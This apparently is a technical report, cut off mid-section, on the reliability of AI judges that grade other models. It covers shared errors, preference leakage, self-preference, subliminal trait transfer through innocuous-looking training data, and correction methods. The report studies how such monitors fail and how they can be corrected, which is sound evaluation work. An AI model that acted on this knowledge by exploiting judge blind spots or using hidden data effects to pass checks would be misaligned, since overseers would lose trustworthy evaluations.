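Kim, Garg and colleagues tested what happens when a judge model grades other models using its own answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated most models less accurate than itself, because it gave them credit for wrong answers it shared. The effect was often largest for models from the judge's own developer. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had missed. A shop that used an older model as the standard might therefore fail to notice that a newer assistant was better.

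Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models to difficult questions. The judges did not see the correct answers. The researchers used the same models' multiple-choice answers to these questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% for Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

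The researchers acknowledge that the correlations don't prove shared mistakes caused the higher scores. Models that make similar mistakes may also write in similar ways, and a judge could be responding to that style. Testing for a causal effect would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

### How many votes a panel is worth

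Some developers take a majority vote among several judges. A formula from survey statistics shows how much shared mistakes reduce the value of the extra votes, by converting n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to a faithfulness check. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

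The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. Telling the judges to reason step by step lowered the panel's value to 1.94 votes.

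Many of the items were ambiguous, and a judge was marked wrong whenever it disagreed with the human majority. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of items.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of machine-made labels for e-commerce, reports a similar figure of 2.6 effective votes for 21 combinations of model and prompt. That panel still beat every individual judge, so even two or three effective votes can be useful. But a developer should not count agreement among 21 judges as 21 separate confirmations.

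Panels with the same average correlation between pairs of judges can also differ in how often all their judges are wrong together. Suppose three judges each get 10 of 100 replies wrong, and every pair shares four mistakes. If all three judges share the same four, they are unanimously wrong on those replies, with no disagreement to prompt a check. If each pair shares a different four, the three are never all wrong on the same reply. The majority vote is then wrong on 12 replies, but one judge disagrees on each, which gives a person reason to check.

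*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) covered 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Some of the 17 may be grading errors, since an earlier version of the automatic grader had scored one model 26 percentage points too low.

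### Why a different family helps only a little

Models from the same family share more mistakes than models from different families, but in most studies the difference is small. The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors.

| Study | Task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | E-commerce labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
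| Chen, 15 models | A mix of four benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, 15 models | Hard multiple-choice questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Whether a claim is true | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The gap in *SynthAVE* is probably larger because some of its judges were the same model with different prompts. In Kohli's study, the three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined models from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

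A lower correlation may not reduce shared mistakes much, because accuracy matters too. Gorbett and colleagues use a version of the earlier formula for two labellers that lets their error rates, p₁ and p₂, differ:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the shop's judge is wrong on 15% of replies. A labeller from the same family is wrong on 10%, and its mistakes have a correlation of 0.36 with the judge's, so both are wrong on 5.4% of replies. A labeller from another family has a lower correlation of 0.26 but is wrong on 20%, so it and the judge are both wrong on 6.7% of replies. The more closely related labeller is therefore the better choice.

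The researchers measured this with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the share of false claims that both accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, it raised the share from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

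A developer's name is only a rough guide to how closely two models are related. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used OpenAI models to find the step where an AI agent went wrong in each of 60 failed runs. Two GPT-6 judges agreed with each other far more often than with GPT-5.5 or o3. The GPT-6 judges tended to pick early steps, while the older models picked later ones or found no mistake. The paper treats its four main judges as two lineages rather than four independent opinions.

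Tieman and Markou compared 38 models without relying on their names. They collected the models' replies to the same 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs. Replies that compress better together than apart share patterns. Models with fewer shared patterns also chose the same wrong answers less often on ten separate benchmarks, though the relationship was modest (average correlation −0.22). By majority vote, groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups. The shop could run this comparison on candidate labellers before paying for any human labels.

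### Common text, common ancestors and copied answers

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common online can reach all of them. If most returns policies on the web treat sale items like any other purchase, every model may learn that a reply about returning a coat doesn't need to mention sale items. Similar later training may add to the effect. Goel and colleagues found that the tendency of more capable models to make similar mistakes was stronger after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

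Either explanation would fit the results in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), where the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But none of these studies of shared errors trained otherwise identical models on separate collections of text, so they can't show how much of the overlap comes from the text.

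There is more direct evidence that models with a common ancestor make the same mistakes. On Helm, two related Llama models, one of which also accepts images, chose the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A developer who chooses a labeller from another company may therefore get a closely related model without knowing it.

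A model can also pick up mistakes by training on another model's answers, though it doesn't copy all of them. Prometheus, for example, trained on GPT-4's critiques and scores. Goel and colleagues had small models label training data for larger ones on 15 language tasks. They looked at test questions that the small model got wrong but that the larger model could answer after training on correct labels. When the larger model trained on the small model's labels instead, it still got 71.9% of these questions right.

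The larger models improved more when their initial mistakes were less like the labeller's. This was partly due to differences in the accuracy gap between the two models, but a weaker correlation (−0.35) remained after controlling for that gap. A judge learns less from a labeller that shares its blind spots than from one that is just as accurate overall but makes different mistakes.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

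Training data can also carry traits that have nothing to do with its visible content. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment in four steps:

1. A prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
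3. A filter removes any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers train a student model on the remaining sequences, then ask for its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat", and the effect is much stronger when teacher and student start from the same base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two students trained on a million number sequences written by a Qwen model. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The student built on Llama did so in only a few percent, up from none before training.

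*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that subliminal learning can occur between models that differ in almost any way, but the effect is usually much weaker. A transfer counted only when a student's preference was stronger than every comparison student's. With small Pythia models, 97% of students met this standard when they started from the same model as the teacher, and the median increase in preference was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and training data order, 19% met it, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

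Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues saw it only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The effect largely disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. But Tang and colleagues also saw it when they trained all of a small model's weights.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether a model can pick up a skill from another model's answers to ordinary, unrelated requests. The answers came from a Qwen model that was good at counting letters. After a student built on the same Qwen model trained on them, its accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to as much as 60%. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron did not improve at all, although it could learn the task from direct examples. If a skill can pass between models this way, a weakness might too, but none of these experiments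 tested that or looked at grading.

For most judges in this report, the risk is probably small because their teachers came from other families. A developer who uses one version of a model to write training data for another version has more reason to worry. Reading the data would be a poor safeguard. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and found 6,575. Machine-learning researchers who read samples predicted the change correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier model given the same samples was correct 86% of the time. Because the search was deliberate, these results don't show how often such effects occur by accident.

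### A blind spot that synthetic data did not deepen

If models tend to repeat their own mistakes, training a model on data generated by the same or a very similar model should make its blind spots worse. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected this in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* but did not consistently find it.

The researchers used a known weakness in how models judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models tend to classify the second sentence as following whenever it uses only words from the first. "The customer was refunded by the shop" contains every word of "The customer refunded the shop", but the second sentence doesn't follow. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 2 7B to write examples of the general task and another to do the task. They then trained the second copy further on the first one's examples and tested it on general questions and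 on questions designed to expose the weakness.

The model was predicted to do better on the general test and worse on the weakness test. Six versions of the model had started with different amounts of human-written training data, and only one clearly showed this result. Another got worse on the weakness test, but not steadily. In most cases, the synthetic examples helped less, or did more harm, than the same number of human-written ones.

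The published counts suggest why the effect was small. Overlapping sentences were more than twice as common in the synthetic data, but 92% of them were labelled "follows", close to the 90% in the human data. To check whether training could worsen the weakness at all, the researchers selected a skewed set in which every "follows" example had the overlap and no other example did. Accuracy on the questions that exposed the weakness then fell towards zero.

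The experiment covers one old model and one weakness. Its generator had also been trained on nearly 400,000 examples with human labels, whereas a generator that works from a few seed rubrics has much less human data to keep its labels accurate. The skewed set also resembles the training data that a labeller would produce if it never flagged a missing sale clause.

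## Judges that favour answers from related models

A judge that catches every mistake can still be unfair if it favours a familiar style. In preference leakage, this bias arises from how the model being judged was trained. For example, a Gemini judge may favour an assistant that was trained on Gemini's answers.

A judge can also learn a similar preference from its training data. If a developer trains a small judge on GPT-4's labels and critiques, and GPT-4 favours its own answers, the small judge can learn to favour GPT-4's answers too. This is called teacher preference bias. A judge may therefore be biased even when its base model is unrelated to the model that wrote the answers, because that model may have been its teacher.

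### Measuring preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 requests. They trained three copies of Mistral 7B, one on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction training, because that training might have added another model's style. The trained copies, called students, then answered questions from two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama compared the students' answers in pairs.

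On AlpacaEval, two of the judges disagreed about which Mistral student was better:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The preference leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student (W) exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student (A):

score = ½ × [(W₁ − A₁)/A₁ + (W₂ − A₂)/A₂]

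GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95%, so the first term is (55.1 − 45.95)/45.95, or 0.199. Gemini's student averages 54.05%, so the second term is 0.169. The mean of the two terms is 0.184, so the leakage score is 18.4%. When two students are about equally good, the score is close to the gap between the win rates that the two judges give the same student, which is 18.3 percentage points here.

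The next table gives the average scores on the two benchmarks, including a later test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Generators and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

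Leakage was substantial in every pair that included Gemini, but close to zero when Llama was paired with GPT-4o or Claude. The exact size of the leakage is less certain. Rewording the judges' prompt raised the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard, and lowered it from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval.

### Closer relatives and copied text

The generator and the judge can be different models. Li and colleagues varied how the two were related, using Mistral student models and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

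| Relationship between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then used on the same requests | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, then used on different requests | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same developer but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

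In the second and third rows, a student of GPT-4o or Gemini wrote the answers used to train a new student. The leakage was nearly as strong after this extra step. A team that generates training text with an open model could therefore pass on the style of a commercial model without using that model.

The last row suggests that distantly related models cause little leakage, but the older judges were also weaker. If they made more random errors, the win rates from their verdicts would move towards 50%, which would shrink the gap that the score measures.

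Li and colleagues diluted one generator's answers in the training data with human-written text or text from other models. The score fell only gradually as the generator's share shrank, and they found no safe threshold.

Leakage varied widely with the training method. It was 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning, 5.2% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and −2.7% when the student only saw four of the generator's answers in its prompt. However, the DPO test also changed the source of the training text. The student learned from human-written text and then wrote pairs of answers itself, and the generator only picked the better answer in each pair. The student never trained on the generator's text, which may explain most of the drop. For the shop, this suggests that using a related model to choose between an assistant's own replies is less risky than using it to write replies for the assistant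 to copy.

### Why the score cannot show which judge is right

The leakage score compares judges only with each other, so it can't show how far either judge is from human preferences. In the AlpacaEval example, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of comparisons according to GPT-4o and 36.8% according to Gemini. The score would be 18.4% whether people preferred the student 55% of the time, which would mean Gemini underrated it, or 37% of the time, which would mean GPT-4o overrated it. It would also be 18.4% if people preferred the student 70% of the time and both judges underrated it.

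A score near zero is just as ambiguous. GPT-4o and Llama might have no preference for their own students, or they might agree because they both favour the same style. A high score may also partly reflect reasonable disagreement. If one developer trains its model to write and reward brief answers and another does the same with detailed ones, their judges will disagree about which of two good replies is better.

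Human labels are needed to tell these cases apart, so Li and colleagues had three annotators compare students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Gemini favoured its students most relative to the annotators' majority votes, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. This ranking is tentative because, with 100 questions, a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

The researchers also took human preferences from existing datasets that include Vicuna and Alpaca, two open models trained on output from OpenAI models. GPT-4's wrong verdicts leaned towards the favoured side by 17.8 percentage points. This supports a real bias, but the paper describes the comparison both as pairs that include a student model's answer and as pairs that set a student's answer against GPT-4's own. If the second description is right, the result could partly or entirely reflect GPT-4's preference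 for itself.

Evidence from public leaderboards is weaker still. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena, which relies on users' votes. The two leaderboards also use different questions, and three models are too few to rule out chance.

Comparing a judge with an unrelated control judge can at least show whether it favours related models more than the control does. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which covers an AI coach for dental hygiene, uses this comparison to check whether a Claude judge favours models trained on Claude-generated data. It flags a bias only if the Claude judge differs from the control in the expected direction and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. But the control is also a language model, so it could share the preference.

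### Style as the carrier

Judges don't seem to need to recognise their students' answers to favour them. When Li and colleagues asked each judge whether an answer came from its student, the judges were right 41% to 53% of the time. When asked to pick their student's answer from a pair, they were right 30% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

Yet a small BERT classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This shows that each generator left a detectable pattern in its student's writing. The classifier had trained on examples of the students' writing and the judges had not, so the judges might still be able to learn to do the same.

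To find out which features matter, the researchers had a Qwen model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. Gemini 1.5 was no longer available, so they used Gemini 2.0 as a judge instead.

| What the rewriting removed | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style, such as tone and sentence rhythm | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording | 11.2% | 18.2% |

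Removing style or format cut leakage by almost half in one pair but by less than a quarter in the other. The remaining leakage may come from the content of the answers or from traces of style that survived the rewriting. Having one model rewrite both answers could also make them more alike in every respect, so the effect of any single feature is hard to isolate.

Leakage was weakest on maths questions and stronger on open-ended tasks such as writing. The shop's assistant writes free text, so leakage could affect its scores.

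### Judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts

Teacher preference bias depends on how the judge was trained, so testing for it requires a different experiment. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B judges on pairs of answers with labels and critiques from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The pairs came from two existing sets, Auto-J and the Prometheus 2 project's Preference Collection.

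The judges were tested on ordinary human preferences from Chatbot Arena and on a filtered version of OffsetBias, a dataset designed to expose biased judges. In the filtered version, GPT-4 wrote every worse answer after being prompted to go off topic, leave things out or include errors. Other models wrote the better answers. The table shows how often the judges chose correctly.

| Training data | Chatbot Arena, taught by GPT-3.5 | Chatbot Arena, taught by GPT-4 | OffsetBias, taught by GPT-3.5 | OffsetBias, taught by GPT-4 |
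|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J, all pairs | 56.5% | 58.3% | 26.9% | 18.2% |
| Auto-J, same label from both teachers | 56.3% | 59.0% | 23.0% | 18.0% |
| Preference Collection, all pairs | 53.8% | 58.5% | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| Preference Collection, same label from both teachers | 53.3% | 56.2% | 32.0% | 24.7% |

GPT-4 was the better teacher on ordinary comparisons but the worse one when it had written the bad answer. A developer who tested only on ordinary comparisons would choose GPT-4 without noticing the problem.

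In the rows with matching labels, both judges trained on the same pairs and verdicts but different critiques. The judge taught by GPT-4 did worse on OffsetBias by 5.0 points with the Auto-J data and 7.3 points with Preference Collection, so some of the bias must come from the critiques. Liu and colleagues conclude that some also comes from the labels because, they say, the gap was larger when they used all pairs. That is true for Auto-J, where the gap was 8.7 points, but not for Preference Collection, where it was 6.1.

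One case shows how critiques in the training data might teach a judge to favour answers from a related model. A user asked for two possible topics for a persuasive essay. One answer gave two short, suitable topics. The other, which GPT-4 had written to be deliberately bad, proposed themes for a classroom debate and listed arguments on each side. The trained judge chose GPT-4's answer for its vivid language and depth of knowledge, and overlooked that it was about debates rather than essays. GPT-4 had praised similar qualities, such as rich information and deep analysis, in the critiques used to train the judge.

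The OffsetBias results don't prove a preference for GPT-4 specifically. Every judge in the table did worse than guessing, and even the untrained Mistral model was right only 32.2% of the time. The bad answers were often detailed and polished, so the judges may favour such answers whichever model wrote them. A cleaner test would include equally polished bad answers from another model.

Leaving out the critiques may not solve the problem either. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that judges trained first on a teacher's reasoning showed less bias than judges trained on labels alone, and that GPT-4o's reasoning worked best. However, the paper tested for general judging biases, not for a preference for the teacher's answers.

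### AGDe-Judge: correcting labels and critiques

Liu and colleagues propose a repair called AGDe-Judge. It keeps GPT-4 as the teacher but adds an assistant model that is less likely to favour GPT-4's answers. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5 7B in this role. The method has three stages:

1. **Filter the labels.** The assistant labels the same pairs as GPT-4. The researchers use DPO to train a separate model on pairs where the two agree, then use that model to check how clearly the preferred answer in each training example beats the other. They drop examples where the margin is too small.
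2. **Rewrite the critiques.** The assistant lists the serious flaws in both answers. It then writes a new critique from this list and GPT-4's original critique.
3. **Train the judge.** The judge learns from the remaining labels and the new critiques.

The margin in the first stage is

t = log[p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)] − log[p(other)/p₀(other)]

where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the separate model assigns to an answer before and after DPO. A large t means that training on the agreed pairs made the preferred answer much more likely relative to the other. A wrong or biased label should tend to produce a small or negative t. The researchers set the threshold at 5.

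The table compares the resulting judges, all trained on the Auto-J pairs.

| Source of labels and critiques | Chatbot Arena | RewardBench | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Mistral) | 46.2% | 83.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4 | 58.3% | 96.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.5% | 93.1% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.5% | 91.5% | 36.0% |
| AGDe-Judge with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.8% | 94.7% | 39.1% |
| AGDe-Judge with Qwen2.5 7B | 60.8% | 94.5% | 37.3% |

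AGDe-Judge more than doubled the score on OffsetBias and lost less than two points on RewardBench, but it still chose GPT-4's bad answer about 60% of the time. With Qwen as the assistant, replacing GPT-4 with Qwen as the teacher would have achieved most of the improvement, with a score of 36.0%. The full method mainly added better accuracy on ordinary comparisons in that case. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the assistant, combining the two teachers reduced the bias more than using either alone.

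Rewriting the critiques reduced the bias more than filtering the labels did. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the assistant, filtering the labels alone gave 27.4% on OffsetBias, rewriting the critiques alone gave 33.5%, and doing both gave 39.1%. The result fell to 27.7% with a threshold of 0, which removed too few bad labels, and to 23.9% with a threshold of 10, which left too few examples. The researchers compared thresholds on the same benchmarks they report, so the 39.1% may be somewhat too high.

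### When the judge's own answer is better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on maths, factual and coding questions, whose answers can be checked without a judge. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The analysis focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

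When the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own answers to maths questions, those answers were correct more than 95% of the time. On the factual and coding questions, they were correct 81% to 89% of the time. A leaderboard that counted every such choice as bias would therefore greatly exaggerate the bias.

But strong judges were poor at rejecting their own wrong answers. When Qwen2.5 72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time on maths and 73% on factual questions. Most of a strong judge's votes for itself can still be justified, because it is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge's answer is the correct one in 96 of 100 pairs, and it chooses itself in all 96 and in three of the other four. About 97% of its votes for itself are justified, even though it misses three of its four mistakes.

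A judge may vote for its own wrong answer because it cannot solve the problem and so cannot tell which answer is right, rather than because it prefers its own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favoured the replacement just as often, its original votes were not evidence of self-preference.

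On the factual questions, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62.0%, only 19.3 percentage points above the baseline, which is the average vote it gave other models' wrong answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this baseline. About half of the experiments still showed a statistically significant effect, mostly with larger models. If some of the other models were related to the judge, the baseline would also hide a preference for the judge's model family.

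The correction changes the explanation, but the shop is still harmed. A judge that can't spot an error has a blind spot even if it approves that error from any model. Chen and colleagues found that judges wrongly voted for their own answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, but Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent once they used their baseline.

The objection that judges may favour related models' answers because those answers are better is weaker against preference leakage. Both judges compare the same answers, so one student being better cannot by itself make each judge favour its own student. Better quality also doesn't explain the OffsetBias results, where GPT-4's answers were worse by design.

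### Self-preference under a rubric

A rubric might reduce self-preference because it specifies exactly what the judge should check. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on yes/no criteria. For coding problems, each criterion was whether the program would pass a particular test, so running the program showed whether the criterion was met.

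One study measured how often a judge wrongly passed criteria that an answer had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, the ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5 was still the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On simple instructions such as "no commas", only two judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

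Strong models tend to fail on harder tests, and their mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues compared only answers that were about equally hard to grade. GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the effect. Style also seems an unlikely reason for a judge to think that a program will pass a test. A model that misunderstood the problem when writing the program may misunderstand it again when grading, which would be a shared miss rather than a preference for familiar style.

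On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, the bias changed models' overall scores. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its general strictness would predict, and the small Gemma 4B gave itself 10.9 more. The Llama judges showed no clear self-preference. The reference grades came from a majority vote of five models, so these figures are less reliable than those for code. Criteria about communication produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy.

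Judges showed much weaker self-preference on the instruction-following test when they graded with rubrics than when they were asked which of two answers was better. Combining judges from five model families also reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Newer models show the same tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from four families answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, compared with 4.7 from the other seven judges.

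Removing the judges' five broad criteria, which included accuracy and completeness, left the bias almost unchanged at 1.26 places. Revealing the authors' names reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places, so hiding names offers little protection against it.

A judge can also strongly prefer its own answers even when the gap in rank is small. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, but only 0.97 places higher than the other judges did. Those judges placed the answers second on average, so Claude could raise them by only about one place.

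Ansari and colleagues had not completed their review by doctors, so their measure has the same limit as the leakage score. GPT-5.6 Sol may sometimes have been right about an answer that the other judges underrated. But the eight judges can't all have been right, because they ranked the same answers differently.

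## Checking and correcting a judge with independent evidence

When two judges rank the same answers differently, a third verdict from a similar model may only repeat one judge's mistake. Remedies for a biased judge differ mainly in how much information they add from outside the models involved. A new prompt adds none, a judge from another model family adds some, and human labels, program checks and deliberately planted errors add the most.

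### Five remedies for preference leakage

Li and colleagues tested five remedies with GPT-4 on pairs of answers that people had already compared. In each pair, GPT-4 was expected to favour one side because of its relationship to a model that wrote one of the answers. The researchers measured the remaining preference by its error bias:

error bias = W₁/N₁ − W₂/N₂

N₁ is the number of pairs in which people preferred the other answer, and W₁ is how many of those the judge got wrong by choosing the favoured one. N₂ is the number of pairs in which people preferred the favoured answer, and W₂ is how many of those the judge got wrong. If each group has 100 pairs and the judge makes 30 mistakes in the first and 12 in the second, its error bias is 18 percentage points. A judge that made 30 mistakes in each group would have an error bias of zero, because the measure shows whether mistakes lean to one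 side, not how many there are.

| Remedy | What it does | Error bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 17.8 |
| Prompting | Warns the judge against favouring its own side | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Has the judge reason before its verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the prompts or answers before judging | 18.7 |
| Fixed calibration | Shifts every verdict by the average lean on a held-out set | 20.7 |
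| Contextual calibration | Shifts each verdict by the lean on similar held-out examples | 7.3 |

The warning and the paraphrasing had no measurable effect. Rewriting the answers' style had nearly halved the leakage score for one pair of judges, but that score doesn't measure how far a judge is from human preferences.

A held-out set is not enough by itself, since the fixed calibration made the bias slightly worse. GPT-4's bias presumably varied with the request, so applying the same average shift to every request overcorrected some verdicts and undercorrected others. It is also unclear how much human judgment went into the best result, because the paper describes the calibration in terms of the judge's own probabilities and does not say whether the human preferences helped set the adjustment.

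### What a second model family adds

A model from another family can expose mistakes specific to one family. Adding one to training allowed AGDe-Judge to reduce its bias towards GPT-4's answers. But nine judges from seven families provided only about as much evidence as two independent votes, so agreement across families is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves, used agents and judges from a single model family, so it could not determine whether the faults it found were typical of judges or specific to that family. The paper describes replication with another family as the most valuable follow-up. That would not fix its other weakness. People had scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality test cases, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39.

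A judge from a second model family is most useful to the shop for choosing which replies people should read. If the two judges disagree about a reply, at least one is wrong. The shop still needs to check some of the replies the judges agree on, because both can miss the same error.

### Evidence from outside the judges

Some checks don't require a model. A program can look up an order to see whether the coat was a sale item, then list every reply that offered store credit for a sale item. It can check all the shop's replies, but it can only find faults that show up in a database.

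Planted errors, such as a sale clause deleted from a correct reply, test the judge on faults the shop already knows about. If the judge caught 100 out of 100 such deletions, its true miss rate for them would probably be below 3%. The test can't show how common the fault is among real replies, or which other faults the judge misses.

Only human labels on a random sample of real replies can do both. These labels are expensive, so statisticians have developed ways to combine a few hundred of them with a judge's verdicts on thousands of other replies.

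### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose the judge passes 84% of the assistant's replies. Two numbers describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of sound replies that it passes, and specificity is the share of faulty replies that it catches. The observed pass rate combines the sound replies it passes and the faulty ones it lets through:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

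Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models. If people label a sample of the replies and find a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, the true rate is 0.44/0.55, or 80%.

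Now suppose the shop saves money by having a model related to the judge label the sample. This model overlooks the same missing conditions as the judge and labels those replies as sound, so the shop calculates a specificity of 0.95.

| Who labelled the sample | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.60 | 80.0% |
| Related model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 87.8% |

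The raw figure was 4 points too high, and the "corrected" one is 7.8 points too high. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula recovers the pass rate that the sample's labeller would have given. It therefore removes the effect of the judge's disagreements with the labeller and keeps the mistakes they share.

The judge's errors also make improvements look smaller. With these error rates, the observed rate changes by only 0.55 points for each point of real change, so an assistant that improved from 80% to 90% would appear to improve from 84% to 89.5%. The correction undoes this by dividing by 0.55, which also magnifies any sampling error. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels, 95% intervals based on the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

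### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the labels more directly. Their method measures the average gap between the judge and people on a small random sample, then subtracts it from the judge's average on everything else:

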